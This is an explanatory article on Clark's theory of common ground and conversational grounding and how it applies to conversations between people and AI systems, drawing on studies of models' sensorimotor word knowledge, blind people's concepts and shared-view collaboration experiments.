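# Common Ground and Grounding Between People and AI Systems

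## Common ground and grounding in human conversation

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people mutually believe they share. Grounding is the work they do together to establish that they have understood one another well enough for their current purpose. The best-known account of both comes from the psychologist Herbert Clark and his colleagues at Stanford University, who developed it from the early 1980s by studying human conversation. An AI system has no human body or upbringing, and it often cannot see its partner's surroundings. Researchers therefore now ask whether each part of the account still holds when one partner is a machine.

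Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, compare a conversation to a piano duet. The players have to coordinate content by choosing the same piece, and process by matching each other's entrances, tempo and loudness. People in conversation have to coordinate both too. If Alan says "my dogs" to mean his feet, Barbara has to understand that meaning. He should also speak only when he thinks she is listening, and she has to let him know that she is. This coordination draws on the common ground they already have, and each successful utterance adds a little to it.

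The word "grounding" has two other uses in research on AI. Symbol grounding is the question of how words connect to things in the world, such as how "candle" comes to refer to candles. Engineers also talk about grounding a model's answers in documents, databases or sensor readings. In their summer-school course *Computational Models of Conversational Grounding*, Jokinen and Traum (2026) call this knowledge grounding and distinguish it from conversational grounding. The difference matters in practice because a system can quote the right page of a manual without finding out whether its user understood it. Here, "grounding" alone means conversational grounding.

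### The regress in "mutual"

In everyday speech, two people share a belief if both of them hold it. Clark and Marshall (1981), in *Definite reference and mutual knowledge*, showed that this is too weak even for an ordinary phrase like "the movie showing at the Roxy tonight". They used a series of short stories in which Ann wants to use that phrase and Bob has to work out which film she means. Ann and Bob read in the morning newspaper that the Roxy is showing *A Day at the Races*, but the late edition corrects the film to *Monkey Business*.

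Suppose only Ann sees the correction. She knows what is on, but Bob will think of the wrong film. Now suppose Bob has also seen it, and Ann knows this because she recognises his red circle around the notice, but Bob doesn't know that she has seen it. He will assume she is still going by the morning paper and will again pick the wrong film. Suppose next that Ann marks the correction in blue pencil and watches, unnoticed, as Bob finds her mark. She now knows that he knows that she knows. But Bob doesn't realise she saw him, so he thinks she believes he is going by the old listing. He may therefore conclude that she means *A Day at the Races*. For every level added, one can invent another story in which that level holds and the reference can still fail.

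Ann seems to need mutual knowledge in the strict sense that the philosopher Stephen Schiffer had defined. Two people A and B mutually know a proposition p when A knows that p, B knows that p, A knows that B knows that p, B knows that A knows that p, and so on without end. The paradox is that checking all these conditions would take forever if each took even a moment, yet people produce phrases like Ann's in a few seconds.

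Even if people checked only the first few levels and stopped, they would have many statements to check. For n people, level k of the list contains n^k separate statements, so four levels come to n + n² + n³ + n⁴. Clark (2025), in *Common Ground*, calculates that this is 30 statements for two people, 120 for three, 340 for four, and more than 11,000 for a guide with nine tourists. Clark and Marshall accepted that people sometimes reason level by level, but thought it unlikely as an everyday method. Volunteers who read puzzles like the Roxy stories appeared to reason in roughly this way, and had more trouble as the stories grew more complex. In one study Clark and Marshall cite, no more than half of the twelve-year-olds could handle reciprocal thoughts at the level of "Ann knows that Bob knows", although children of six to eight already use phrases with "the" correctly much of the time. They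 did not think this settled the matter, since the studies required children to talk explicitly about thoughts about thoughts.

Their stronger argument concerns evidence. Ann's best evidence that Bob knows that she knows which film is on would be that she and Bob had looked at the correction together. But that event supports every other level equally well, so she has no reason to go through the levels at all.

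Clark and Marshall make the point with a candle. Ann and Bob sit across a table with a candle between them, and each can see the other looking at it. Ann assumes that Bob is paying attention, that he is doing so at the same time as she is, and that he reasons as she would. The general rule, which they adapted from the philosopher David Lewis, says that two people mutually know that p if there is some state of affairs G, the basis, for which three things are true:

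1. both people have reason to believe that G is the case;
2. G indicates to each of them that the other has reason to believe it too;
3. G indicates to each of them that p.

In the candle scene, G is the scene itself together with Ann's assumptions about Bob. The middle condition lets Ann infer each further level of knowledge. Bob can see the candle, so Ann knows that he knows it is there. He is in the same position as she is, so he knows that she knows. Ann can work that out too, and she could continue to higher levels indefinitely. Because she could derive any level this way, she does not need to work through them. Lewis called the endless list "a chain of implications, not of steps in anyone's actual reasoning". Clark (1996) quotes this remark in the chapter *Common ground* of his book *Using Language*, against critics who had dismissed the notion because of the regress.

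Clark and Marshall list four sources of such bases. Three involve copresence, which means that two people are in the same situation and can perceive the same things, and each is aware that the other can. Clark and Marshall extend the term to things that exist only in the conversation.

| Basis | What Ann can say to Bob | What she has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| Community membership | "George Washington", as one educated American to another | Both know that they belong to this community, and everyone in it knows who he was |
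| Physical copresence | "that candle", with the candle on the table | Bob is attending to it when she is, and he reasons normally |
| Linguistic copresence | "the candle", after "I bought a candle yesterday" | Bob was attending, reasons normally, understood the earlier mention and remembers it |
| Indirect copresence | "the wick", after she has mentioned the candle | Bob took in the candle, and people in their community know that candles have wicks |

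The stronger the evidence for common ground, the less people have to assume. Ann has to assume very little about a candle in plain view, but if she has only mentioned the candle, she has to trust that Bob understood her words. Clark and Marshall therefore regard physical copresence as the strongest evidence that people generally accept, and they treat linguistic and indirect copresence as incomplete versions of it. Community membership is harder to compare with these because it rests on such different assumptions.

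Clark later sorted the bases for common ground into two broad types. Personal common ground comes from what particular people have perceived or discussed together. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, such as ophthalmologists, San Franciscans or, most broadly, human beings. Strangers can rely on communal common ground only if they can guess what other members know, which they do rather well. Clark's 1996 chapter describes a study by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss in which students at Columbia University looked at pictures of fifteen public figures and rated how identifiable each would be to fellow students. The ratings correlated at 0.95 with how many students could name the person. Among the students, 93 percent could name the actor Woody Allen and 7 percent could name the financier Carl Icahn. The students' own knowledge did bias their guesses. About half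 could name General Alexander Haig, and they rated him much more identifiable than the rest did.

People can also be wrong about what they share. Ann and Bob each act on their own belief about what they have in common, so neither is in a position to see the mistake. Clark imagines a father and son examining a shell on a beach. The father believes they both take it for a snail shell, while the son believes they both take it for a conch. Neither notices the mistake until the father asks, "What did you think of the snail shell?" and the son replies, "What snail shell?"

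### How an utterance becomes common ground

In *Contributing to Discourse*, Clark and Schaefer (1989) found that most theories of discourse in the 1980s assumed that whatever a speaker says goes straight into common ground, either always or unless there is some sign of a problem. They objected that a great deal can go wrong without either person noticing. If Ann says "She's leaving", Bob may not hear her. He may hear "She's sleeping", or think of Diane when Ann means Connie, or suppose that Connie is leaving her husband when she is leaving her job. Ann and Bob then have different ideas of what they share, and each further misunderstanding can build on the last. Clark and Schaefer proposed that the unit of conversation is a contribution, which two people make together.

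Clark and Brennan explain grounding with an example from the London-Lund corpus, a collection of casual British conversations that researchers secretly taped in and around universities. Alan asks Barbara, with a stumble, "do you and your husband have a j- car". She pauses and says "have a car?" He says "yeah", and she says "no".

On the usual view Alan asked his question with his first utterance. Clark and Brennan point out that he can't have, because Barbara's reply makes clear that she hadn't yet understood what he was asking. What he had done by then was make a presentation: he had offered her some words to consider, on the assumption that if she gave him good enough evidence of understanding, he could believe she had understood. A contribution also needs an acceptance, in which the listener gives that evidence and expects the speaker to be satisfied by it. Barbara was not ready to give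 it. After any stretch of speech, a listener may believe herself to be in one of four states:

- State 0: she didn't notice that he said anything.
- State 1: she noticed that he spoke but didn't hear the words correctly.
- State 2: she heard the words correctly but didn't understand what he meant.
- State 3: she understood what he meant.

A listener can be in different states for different parts of the same sentence. Barbara seems to have placed herself in state 3 for most of Alan's question and in state 2 for its last phrase, so she repeated only that phrase. Alan could then tell which part was the problem. If she had said "pardon?", she would have placed herself in state 1 for the whole question, and Alan would have had to repeat all of it.

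"Have a car?" and "yeah" form a side sequence within Barbara's acceptance of Alan's question. This sequence has the same structure as the exchange it interrupts, in that Barbara presents a query and Alan accepts it by answering. When she then says "no", she accepts his "yeah" and shows that she believes she has understood the original question. The two of them now appear, for the first time, to believe that Alan has asked it.

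Even so, an acceptance counts only if the speaker lets it stand. In another conversation from the corpus, one speaker asks who "evaluates" a property, and the other answers that the surveyor does. Her answer shows that she misunderstood the question, so he explains that he meant who decides the asking price. Her first answer had seemed to complete the acceptance, but the question was complete only after she tried again with "whatever people will pay".

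### Three forms of positive evidence

Clark and Brennan argue that listeners should show that they have understood, instead of speaking up only when they haven't, because people who waited only for signs of trouble would often accept things with little justification. They describe three common forms of positive evidence of understanding.

Acknowledgments, such as "uh huh", "yeah", a nod or a remark like "gosh", are the most obvious evidence of understanding. A listener who says "uh huh" passes up a chance to ask for a correction, and so implies that she has followed so far. A relevant next turn is another kind of evidence. An answer that fits the question shows that the listener recognised it as a question and understood what it was about, while an answer that doesn't fit reveals a misunderstanding. Clark and Brennan give an example from the Marx brothers, in which a woman asks Chico where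 she can get hold of him and he warns her that he is ticklish. Continued attention is the most basic evidence. A speaker has reason to think that his listener is following as long as she keeps looking at him in the expected way, and he loses that reason if she turns away, looks puzzled or hangs up the telephone.

Listeners often combine these. Clark and Schaefer cite a count by Stenström in which questioners in the London-Lund conversations followed an answer with an extra "m" or something similar 41 percent of the time. They did so 36 percent of the time face to face and 50 percent of the time on the telephone, where the other person can't see a nod.

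Acknowledgments could also lead to a regress, this time of spoken words. If Barbara's "uh huh" is an utterance, Alan ought to show that he has understood it. His "uh huh" would then need one from her, and no conversation would get past its first sentence. Clark and Schaefer proposed that each piece of evidence calls for weaker evidence in return. In one exchange from the corpus, a speaker reads out a book number, "F six two", the listener repeats it, the speaker says "yes", and the listener says "thanks very much". The speaker needs only a "yes" to confirm the full repetition, and the listener can respond to that "yes" by simply moving the conversation on.

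Clark and Brennan give a simpler reason why the chain can stop there. "Thanks very much" starts the next piece of business and also shows that the listener accepted the "yes", so she did not have to add a separate utterance to show this. Continued attention works in the same way, because looking at someone is not a further statement that they must acknowledge. By answering "no" to Alan's question, Barbara also shows that she has understood it.

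The computer scientist David Traum wanted to build this process into dialogue systems and found the account too loose for that. In *Computational Models of Grounding in Collaborative Systems*, he doubts that evidence can keep getting weaker without reaching none at all, and asks how anyone could tell "little or no evidence needed" from "evidence not needed". He also disputes Clark and Schaefer's ranking of evidence, which puts word-for-word repetition above paraphrase, although a person can repeat a sentence without understanding it.

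Traum's most useful criticism is that the next turn doesn't always show understanding, because someone who carries on talking may have missed the last remark altogether. His test is whether the new turn would make just as much sense if the earlier remark had never occurred. Barbara's "no" would make no sense without Alan's question, so it is strong evidence that she took the question in. A speaker who continues her story after a listener's "m" would probably have continued anyway, so her continuing is very little evidence that she heard it.

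Traum also raises a practical difficulty with the contribution model. Suppose someone says "move the boxcar to Corning" and then "and load it with oranges". The listener might say "ok" once at the end, or once after each part. Nobody can tell whether the presentation was finished after the first part until something else happens, but a program has to decide right away what to do. Traum's alternative breaks the process into grounding acts, which a system can recognise one utterance at a time. A speaker can initiate a unit, continue it, acknowledge it, repair it, ask for a repair, ask for an acknowledgment, or cancel. However, his scheme treats material as either grounded or not, which he conceded was an oversimplification. Jokinen and Traum's 2026 course lists nine degrees of grounding, from material nobody has introduced to material both partners already know.

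### How much is enough, and who does the work

None of this evidence makes understanding certain. Traum points to a proof by Joseph Halpern and Yoram Moses that no number of acknowledgments can guarantee perfect mutual belief when messages may get lost. People settle for a weaker standard, the grounding criterion, which Clark and his colleagues define as met when speaker and listener mutually believe that the listener has understood what the speaker meant "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes".

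How well people need to understand each other depends on their purpose. In *Referring as a collaborative process*, Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs (1986) give the example of a man telling a woman where he lives. She needs to understand every turning if she plans to drive there, but she can miss most of the details if they are making small talk at a party. Callers to directory enquiries need the exact telephone number, so they repeat it digit for digit. Two people in a conversation may also differ, without noticing, in how much understanding they consider enough. A listener who keeps asking questions suggests that the speaker was unclear, and perhaps that she is slow herself, so she has some reason to nod and hope that she will understand later. Her nod still counts as accepting what the speaker said, even though she hasn't fully understood it.

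The same paper discusses who is responsible for making a speaker understood. An older principle of least effort gave this responsibility to the speaker, who should find the shortest expression that lets the listener identify the right thing. Under the philosopher Paul Grice's similar maxims, speakers should be brief and say as much as the occasion requires and no more. Speakers who followed these principles would produce finished phrases, but recorded speech is full of unfinished ones. One speaker says "what's-his-name" and finds the name a moment later. Another says "that tree has, uh, uh" and his partner supplies "tentworms". A student in one of Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs's experiments, describing an abstract figure to a partner who could not see his cards, called it "the person ice skating that has two arms?" with rising intonation.

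Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs explain these cases with the principle of least collaborative effort, under which partners try to minimise their combined work from the start of a contribution until both accept it. A speaker may be short of time, have something too complicated to say in one piece, or not know which description his listener will understand. Planning alone can't solve that last problem. In all three cases, the pair do less work if he offers a rough version and she tells him whether it will do. The student with the ice skater knew that his phrase might fail, so he used a rising tone to ask his partner to tell him if it did.

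The principle also explains why speakers prefer to correct their own mistakes, and to do so before anyone asks, a pattern sociologists had already found in recorded talk. When a listener has to prompt a correction, this usually adds a turn, and the speaker then needs another one to reply. Alan corrected his own "j-" in mid-sentence, adding one syllable, while Barbara's trouble with "have a car" took two more turns to clear up.

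## What people share by being human, and what AI systems have instead

Alan and Barbara could settle the question about the car in four short turns because neither had to explain what people use cars for or why anyone would rather drive than walk. Two strangers from different continents could have left the same things unsaid. In *Using Language*, Clark describes the communal common ground he assumes he shares with any other adult in the world.

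Clark's list begins with the senses. If one person can hear a sound, others in the same place can normally hear it too, and a loud noise or a sudden movement will catch everyone's attention. People also assume that everybody can attend to only so much at once, that objects obey gravity, that living things need food and water and eventually die, and that people everywhere have names, live in groups and exchange goods. Clark describes this as a folk psychology that may be wrong but "allows me to get started", and he cites no experiments for it.

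Some of what a community shares is hard to put into words. Skiers know the feel of cold wind on the face and deep snow under the skis, and Clark thinks people cannot understand many such experiences without having had them. He calls these experiences the ultimate "inside information", his term for what members of a community assume every member knows. Outsiders know only what kinds of things insiders know. Tiredness, hunger and pain seem to be inside information for all humans, although Clark does not say so. This hardly mattered until recently, because only humans could hold a conversation.

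*Towards Properly Implementing Theory of Mind in AI* (van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn, 2025) is a draft paper on theory of mind, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend. However much two people differ, they have the same biology and senses, they both need food and drink, and each knows all this about the other. An AI system has different sensors and a very different "brain", and it needs neither food nor water. A person and an AI system therefore have to establish more things explicitly than two people would, and check more often that they mean the same thing. The paper describes this as manageable in specialist work, where designers can build in what both sides need to know, but much harder for a general assistant, which people can ask about anything.

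Levinson and Toni (2019) made part of this point before chatbots became common. They listed what a robot would need besides language itself in order to use language, including "presumed common ground", shared goals and motives such as politeness. Neither work tests the idea. An experiment would have to give human and AI partners the same background information and measure which gained more from it.

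The argument also combines two claims that need separate evidence. One is that a system without a human body will know less about human life. The other is that neither a person nor a system can take for granted what the other knows, however much that is.

### Reading one message

Suppose someone receives this message on the way to a family meal: "She's been up since four, so go easy at lunch."

Most adults have been up since four in the morning at some time. The reader can remember the heavy eyes, the short temper and how loud a room seems on such a day, and can use that memory to judge roughly how much conversation a person in this state will put up with. None of this has to be put into words, and the reader may arrive speaking more quietly than usual.

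A language model has no such memory, but it can infer a lot from text. "Up" means awake and out of bed. "Four" almost certainly means four in the morning, because the meal is lunch. "So" marks her tiredness as the reason for the request, and "go easy" usually means "be gentle". People have written at length about new babies, night shifts and jet lag, so a model could probably list more effects of a short night than the reader could.

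Neither of them can tell from the message who "she" is. If she is two years old, going easy may mean a short, calm meal. If she is a surgeon called in for an emergency, it may mean not asking about work. If she is a baker, four o'clock is a normal start and hardly a reason for special treatment. "Go easy" could also refer to the wine, or to a quarrel that the sender and the reader both remember. Neither of them can tell which meaning is intended from general knowledge of human life alone, whether they gained it by living or by reading.

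The sender's friend fills these gaps from personal common ground and may not notice them. A stranger could fill them no better than the model, but the sender would see at once that a stranger needed an explanation. Someone who pastes the message into a request for help planning the lunch has less idea what the system will miss.

### What models recover from words

Psychologists measure part of what the body contributes by asking people to rate words. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared human ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings from four language models. "Grounding" in that title means symbol grounding. The human ratings came from two existing collections, the Glasgow Norms and the Lancaster Norms. For the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine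 each word's meaning is, among other qualities. For the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience what each word refers to through six senses, including the sense of the body's inner state, and through actions of five parts of the body.

The models were GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, as OpenAI offered them in mid-2023, and Google's PaLM 2 and Gemini 1.0 Pro. They received nearly the same instructions as the people. But when the researchers asked how much a model experienced something through smelling or moving, it replied that it had no biological body. The researchers therefore asked the models how much "human beings" experience it, whereas the people had described their own experience.

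Xu and colleagues then checked whether a model agreed with individual people as closely as those people agreed with one another. The table shows how many comparisons gave no evidence that the model agreed less closely.

| What the ratings concern | All four models | GPT-4 alone |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness, excitement, size and other qualities not tied to a sense or movement | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 |
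| The six senses | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 |
| Actions of five body parts | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 |

The comparisons for the senses and for movement used far fewer pairs of people. That should have made a shortfall harder to detect, so the small samples cannot explain the drop.

Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results on movement. Knowledge of movement may depend on having moved, or people may write about it less. The second explanation would fit Clark's account, since writers leave out what they expect every reader to know. If so, the knowledge people share most widely is among the knowledge that text covers worst.

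All four models are now old. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 newer models in two ways, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. In one test, the models rated 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, such as touch, self-motion and emotion. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, while people's ratings correlated with each other's at about 0.89. Larger models did better than smaller ones.

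The other test asked for free associations. A person who thinks about "art" may come up with a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers gave each model 293 abstract nouns and asked for four associations with each. They sorted the answers into sensory and motor content, inner states and emotions, social content, and associations with other words. They then measured whether, for example, the nouns that drew emotional associations from people also drew them from the models. The best model reached a correlation of 0.37, against an estimated 0.97 for people. The leading models gave many more word associations than people did and far fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models were not reliably closer to people. A second experiment with 236 abstract words produced similar results.

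The figure of 0.97 compares one group of people with another, so any single person would fall below it too. Even so, the contrast between the tests is large. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover these aspects of meaning when a question names them, but do not draw on them as people do without that prompt. So a model given the message about lunch might correctly answer "Will she be irritable?" and still produce a plan for the afternoon that ignores her tiredness. This is a conjecture, because the study did not test conversations or plans.

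A further weakness of ratings is that a high score may only show that a model has learned how people answer. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, on human ratings of the senses and of movement. The correlation between which words the model treated as similar and which words people did rose from 0.19 to 0.72. Training on Dutch ratings raised the score for English words to 0.58. A version trained on questions and answers improved much less, and on five of the eleven dimensions its ratings were no better than those of the untrained model. The successful versions had learned from people's ratings without gaining any new sense.

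### Adding pictures, sound and movement

If text leaves gaps, other kinds of training might fill them. GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, and Xu and colleagues found that they improved on their text-only predecessors mainly in dimensions related to vision. The strength of a dimension's link to vision accounted for about 70 percent of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5, but only 26 percent of the variation in Gemini's gains over PaLM. The models also differ in many ways that their makers do not disclose, so image training may not be the cause of the gains.

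A fairer comparison is between a language model and the same model after training on images. Roy and Wang (2026) made this comparison with Meta's Llama models in *Grounded Concreteness*, testing both versions on text alone. The versions trained on images came closer to people's judgments of how concrete words are, and their advantage was larger on questions with concrete content.

Singh, He and Linzen (2026), in *A Failure of Imagination*, got a less encouraging result with two older open models, Qwen2.5-VL and Pixtral. They gave the models code for drawing rectangles and trapeziums, with the edges in shuffled order, and asked how many there were of each. Both shapes have four corners, so the models had to work out something about the angles to tell them apart. The task is easy when the picture is shown. Given only the code, the image-trained models did no better than their text-only counterparts,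 and the researchers found no more visual structure in their internal activity. They then trained one model to predict, from the code, the internal state that the picture would have produced. Its counts improved, so the problem seems to be the usual way of adding images to a language model.

A person who reads such code can sketch the shapes or try to picture them. These two models could process images but did not use that ability to picture the shapes when they read the code. Chlapanis and colleagues found a similar pattern with free associations, although Roy and Wang's gains on ordinary questions show that image training sometimes helps with text.

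For sound, researchers have mostly tested what text-only models already know. People can judge from memory which of two familiar things is louder or higher in pitch. *AuditoryBench++* (Ok, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models often cannot. *How Auditory Knowledge in LLM Backbones Shapes Audio Language Models* (2026) adds that they have consistent trouble with phonology, the sound structure of speech, which spelling only partly conveys.

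Milano and Nolfi (2026), in *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, trained a simulated agent to carry out instructions such as "pick up the blue key" in a small grid world. The agent had never learned from ordinary text, so whatever it encoded about the words came from acting on them. Its internal arrangement of the instructions still resembled that of several large language models, with a similarity score of 0.70 to 0.73 out of 1. Text therefore seems to carry some of the structure that action also teaches. But the agent learned by copying a scripted demonstrator in a world without weight, heat or fatigue, and its 108 instructions were all the combinations of six verb phrases, three objects and six colours.

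A robot's body does not solve the problem by itself either. *Lost in Reconstruction*, a 2026 analysis of models that control robots from images and instructions, points out that these models are trained to move accurately through physical space. They then have to learn how those movements relate to verbs in later training.

### Reading about life, and growing up blind

One objection to the argument is that models are trained on far more text about human life than anyone could read. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that a person would need 20,000 years to read GPT-3's training text. Such a model has been trained on more accounts of sleepless nights than any parent or nurse has come across. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) explains that this helps because the text already contains the products of other people's sensory and social experience, which a model can use without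 having had the experience. On this view, models should do well on subjects that people have written about often, accurately and consistently, and less well on others.

The objection refutes the claim that a system without a body must know little about human life. The results on emotion and pleasantness support the objection, as do the 2026 ratings. The objection is weaker for things people seldom write down.

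People who have been blind from birth provide a second objection. The neuroscientist Marina Bedny and her colleagues at Johns Hopkins University found that people born blind understand that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to the US National Eye Institute (2021). This contradicts the philosopher John Locke, who thought that a blind person could never truly understand colour. Barratt, in the British Psychological Society's research digest, writes that people born blind can make similar inferences about objects they have never met before, and that they almost certainly learned to do so through language.

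Language does not convey everything. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which blind and sighted people agreed that elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences* reports that the two groups share substantial knowledge but differ in fine detail, most of all for animals. In *Neural specialization for 'visual' concepts emerges in the absence of vision*, agreement was lowest for birds, although blind people's brains still showed the usual specialisation for living things.

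These findings refute Locke, but they apply only partly to language models. Blind people lack one sense but have the others, along with hunger, fatigue and a childhood among people who talked to them. In Medical Xpress' *Flamingoes, elephants and sharks* (2019), Bedny explained their knowledge of elephants and lions by saying they are "members of the same culture". A blind reader would have no trouble with the message about lunch. The research shows that someone who already has a human life can learn about appearance from language, but not that language could supply the rest of that life.

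### Knowledge that neither side can count on

Even if both objections succeed and a model knows everything about tiredness that a person does, that knowledge would still not be in their common ground. As Clark and Marshall's candle example showed, common ground needs a basis from which each partner can tell that the other has it too.

In an example from Clark's 1996 chapter, a father and son both believe the father will be home at six, and each thinks the other knows it. The father thinks so because he left his son a note, but the son never read it. The son thinks so because he left his father a note, but the father never got it. Their beliefs agree, but neither is justified in thinking that they share them.

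A person and a model are in a similar position with regard to being up since four. The person knows about it from bad mornings and the model from text, and neither source tells one side what the other has. Between two people, being human serves as the basis. Each can see that the other is human, and so each can see that the other can see it. (Whether a model can have beliefs of this sort at all is a separate question.)

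Membership of smaller communities gives people and chatbots little common ground either. When Clark learns that someone is an ophthalmologist, he infers that she knows all about eyes, and a fellow ophthalmologist can infer much more. Chatbots can have the facts of ophthalmology without having belonged to the profession. In his entry for the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Clark writes that the only community English-speaking chatbots share with people is "English speakers". A nuclear physicist who talks to a chatbot will wonder whether she can mention leptons as she would to a colleague. If she asked, a current model could explain leptons, but its answer would be poor evidence that it shares anything else a colleague knows, such as what a long night in the laboratory is like.

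A model is trained on text about people in general, but it may have no information about the age, health or profession of the person using it, or how that person slept. A human partner in the same room might pick up some of this by looking.

People who misjudge what a system knows are likely to expect it to know what they know, just as the Columbia students who could name General Haig tended to expect others to be able to name him too. Van der Meulen and colleagues add that a robot seems more human when it uses human speech patterns and more intelligent when it looks human. A fluent reply may therefore lead a user to assume that the system has other things that usually come with fluent speech, including a body and a background. Their first advice to designers is "Do not fake it", because a system that only seems human leads people to make assumptions that it cannot meet. They want developers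 to explain how a system perceives the world and acts on what it takes to be true, so that users can build a "theory of AI mind". The system should in turn state its intentions and show how it has interpreted what the user is doing. They also consider designing a system to work so much like a human that people could rely on their usual assumptions, but think this would be far harder.

Experience with a model weakens the reply somewhat. Someone who has used one model every day for months has good evidence of what it knows about tiredness, and does not need to explain tiredness to it again. That evidence loses some of its value when the company replaces the model. It can also mislead, if Chlapanis and colleagues are right that models do not reliably use knowledge they show when asked unless someone asks for it.

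The argument for giving an AI partner more context is much stronger when it rests on what each side can safely assume than when it rests on the AI's ignorance of human life. The person who sends the message about lunch to a model doesn't need to explain that people who get up at four are tired. It would help to say who she is, what "go easy" covers, and that the plan should allow for her tiredness.

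### The comparison with double empathy

Van der Meulen and colleagues connect this problem to a debate about autism. Psychologists long held that autistic people lack theory of mind. The "double empathy problem" is a different account, in which autistic people understand one another fairly well, as do non-autistic people, but each group misreads the other, so the fault does not lie with autistic people alone. Van der Meulen and colleagues see the same effect across cultures. People interpret a story character's beliefs more quickly and accurately when the characters and objects come from their own culture. The researchers presume, without testing it, that such principles also apply to some degree between people and AI systems.

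The comparison is useful because it draws attention to misunderstanding on both sides. Much research on AI is only about whether a model understands people. If people also misunderstand models, improving the model will fix only part of the problem, and it makes sense to teach users how a system works.

The cases differ in other respects. The double empathy account depends on the claim that people within each group understand each other well. A proper parallel would need evidence that AI systems understand one another better than they understand people. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models' associations resemble other models' more than people's, but models can give similar answers to a list of nouns without reaching an understanding with one another.

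People and models are also less evenly matched than autistic and non-autistic people are. Models have learned from an enormous record of human life, while most people have read very little about how models work. Another difference is that autistic and non-autistic people both belong to the widest community, humanity. They may experience a noisy restaurant very differently, but both know what it is like to be hungry and short of sleep, and each knows that the other knows this too.

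## Perceiving the same situation: cameras, screens, speech and robots

In Clark and Marshall's example, the candle was common ground for Ann and Bob because each saw the other looking at it. This kind of copresence creates common ground even between two people who know nothing about each other.

Suppose now that the object is a cup, and that one partner is a model that receives pictures from the other's phone. The cup is in the picture, so the model has access to it. The person sees only her phone, so she can't tell whether the cup was in the frame or whether the model has distinguished it from the bowl next to it. The model has no evidence of where she is looking unless another camera faces her. Copresence therefore requires both access to the image and mutual awareness, for which each partner needs evidence that the other has noticed the same thing.

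### Eight constraints of a medium

Clark and Brennan expected people to ground in whatever way takes the least joint effort, and pointed out that this depends on the medium. Face to face, a listener can time an "okay" so that it shows understanding without interrupting. When two people type to each other, the same "okay" is hard to time and may get in the other person's way. Clark and Brennan listed eight properties of a medium that affect grounding between two people, A and B:

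- Copresence: A and B are in the same surroundings and can see and hear what the other is doing and looking at.
- Visibility: they can see each other. On a video call they may still not see what the other is looking at.
- Audibility: they speak, so they can hear timing and intonation.
- Cotemporality: B receives a message at roughly the time A produces it.
- Simultaneity: both can send and receive at once, as when a listener smiles while the speaker is talking.
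- Sequentiality: their turns stay in order, with no unrelated messages in between.
- Reviewability: B can go back to what A said.
- Revisability: A can change a message privately before B receives it.

Face-to-face conversation has the first six properties, while letters and email have only the last two. The telephone has the first six except copresence and visibility. Clark and Brennan had only human partners in mind. The next table applies their list to four common ways of working with an AI system, although individual products differ.

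| Constraint | Text chat | Live voice | Voice with a shared screen or camera | Robot in the room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copresence | No | No | Partly: the model receives pictures of some of what the person sees | Same place, but different senses |
| Visibility | No | No | One way at most: a camera may show the person, who sees no partner | Both ways, if the robot has cameras |
| Audibility | No | Yes, but a system that first turns speech into text loses intonation | As with live voice | As with live voice |
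| Cotemporality | One message at a time | Yes, with some delay | Yes for speech, but pictures may be late or infrequent | Yes, with some delay |
| Simultaneity | No | Only if the system can listen while it speaks | As with live voice | Yes for movement; speech as with live voice |
| Sequentiality | Yes | Yes | Yes for speech, but a picture may not match the remark it arrives with | Yes |
| Reviewability | Yes | Only with a transcript or recording | Depends on which words and pictures the system keeps | Depends on what the robot stores |
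| Revisability | Yes | The model can prepare a sentence before speaking; the person mostly can't | As with live voice | As with live voice |

Text chat is closest to what Clark and Brennan called keyboard teleconferencing, in which two people typed to each other and could see the last few lines on the screen. The other columns fit the original scheme less well because it gives each medium a single set of properties. That works for the telephone, where both callers hear each other in much the same way, but with an AI partner the two directions often differ. A person who shares her screen sees it continuously, while the model may receive one picture a second, or only one with each message. If an error message appears and vanishes between two pictures, she sees it and the model doesn't. She usually doesn't know which pictures the model received, so she may assume they both saw the error.

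When one partner is a robot, copresence is also weaker evidence of shared perception than it was in the original list. Two people in a room have roughly the same senses, so being there together is good evidence of what each can perceive. A robot in the same room may have cameras that miss things any person would notice.

### What people gain from a shared view

Early experiments compared people who could see each other with people who could only talk, and concluded that seeing made little difference to how well they described things. Later researchers gave people a view of the work instead of their partner's face, but this did not always help. *Language Efficiency and Visual Technology* (Gergle, Kraut and Fussell, 2004) describes a study in which people repaired a bicycle with help from an expert. They were much faster with the expert beside them than on an audio link. Adding a head-mounted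 camera so that the distant expert could see the bicycle did not make them faster. The camera slipped on the wearer's head, and its field of view and transmission also caused problems.

Gergle and colleagues used a computer puzzle to find out which features of a shared view matter. A Helper sees a finished pattern, and a Worker must build it from four of eight blocks. They can talk freely but can't see each other, and the software controls how much of the Worker's screen the Helper sees. After the 2004 experiment, they reported three more in *Using Visual Information for Grounding and Awareness in Collaborative Tasks* (2013).

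| Experiment | What the Helper saw of the Worker's puzzle | Average seconds per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| 2004, 12 pairs | Immediate view / view delayed by 3 seconds / nothing | 52 / 70 / 77 |
| 2013, first experiment, 12 pairs | Immediate view / view delayed by 3 seconds / nothing | 51 / 69 / 75 |
| 2013, second experiment, 32 pairs | Continuous view / snapshots sent by the Worker | 50 / 73 |
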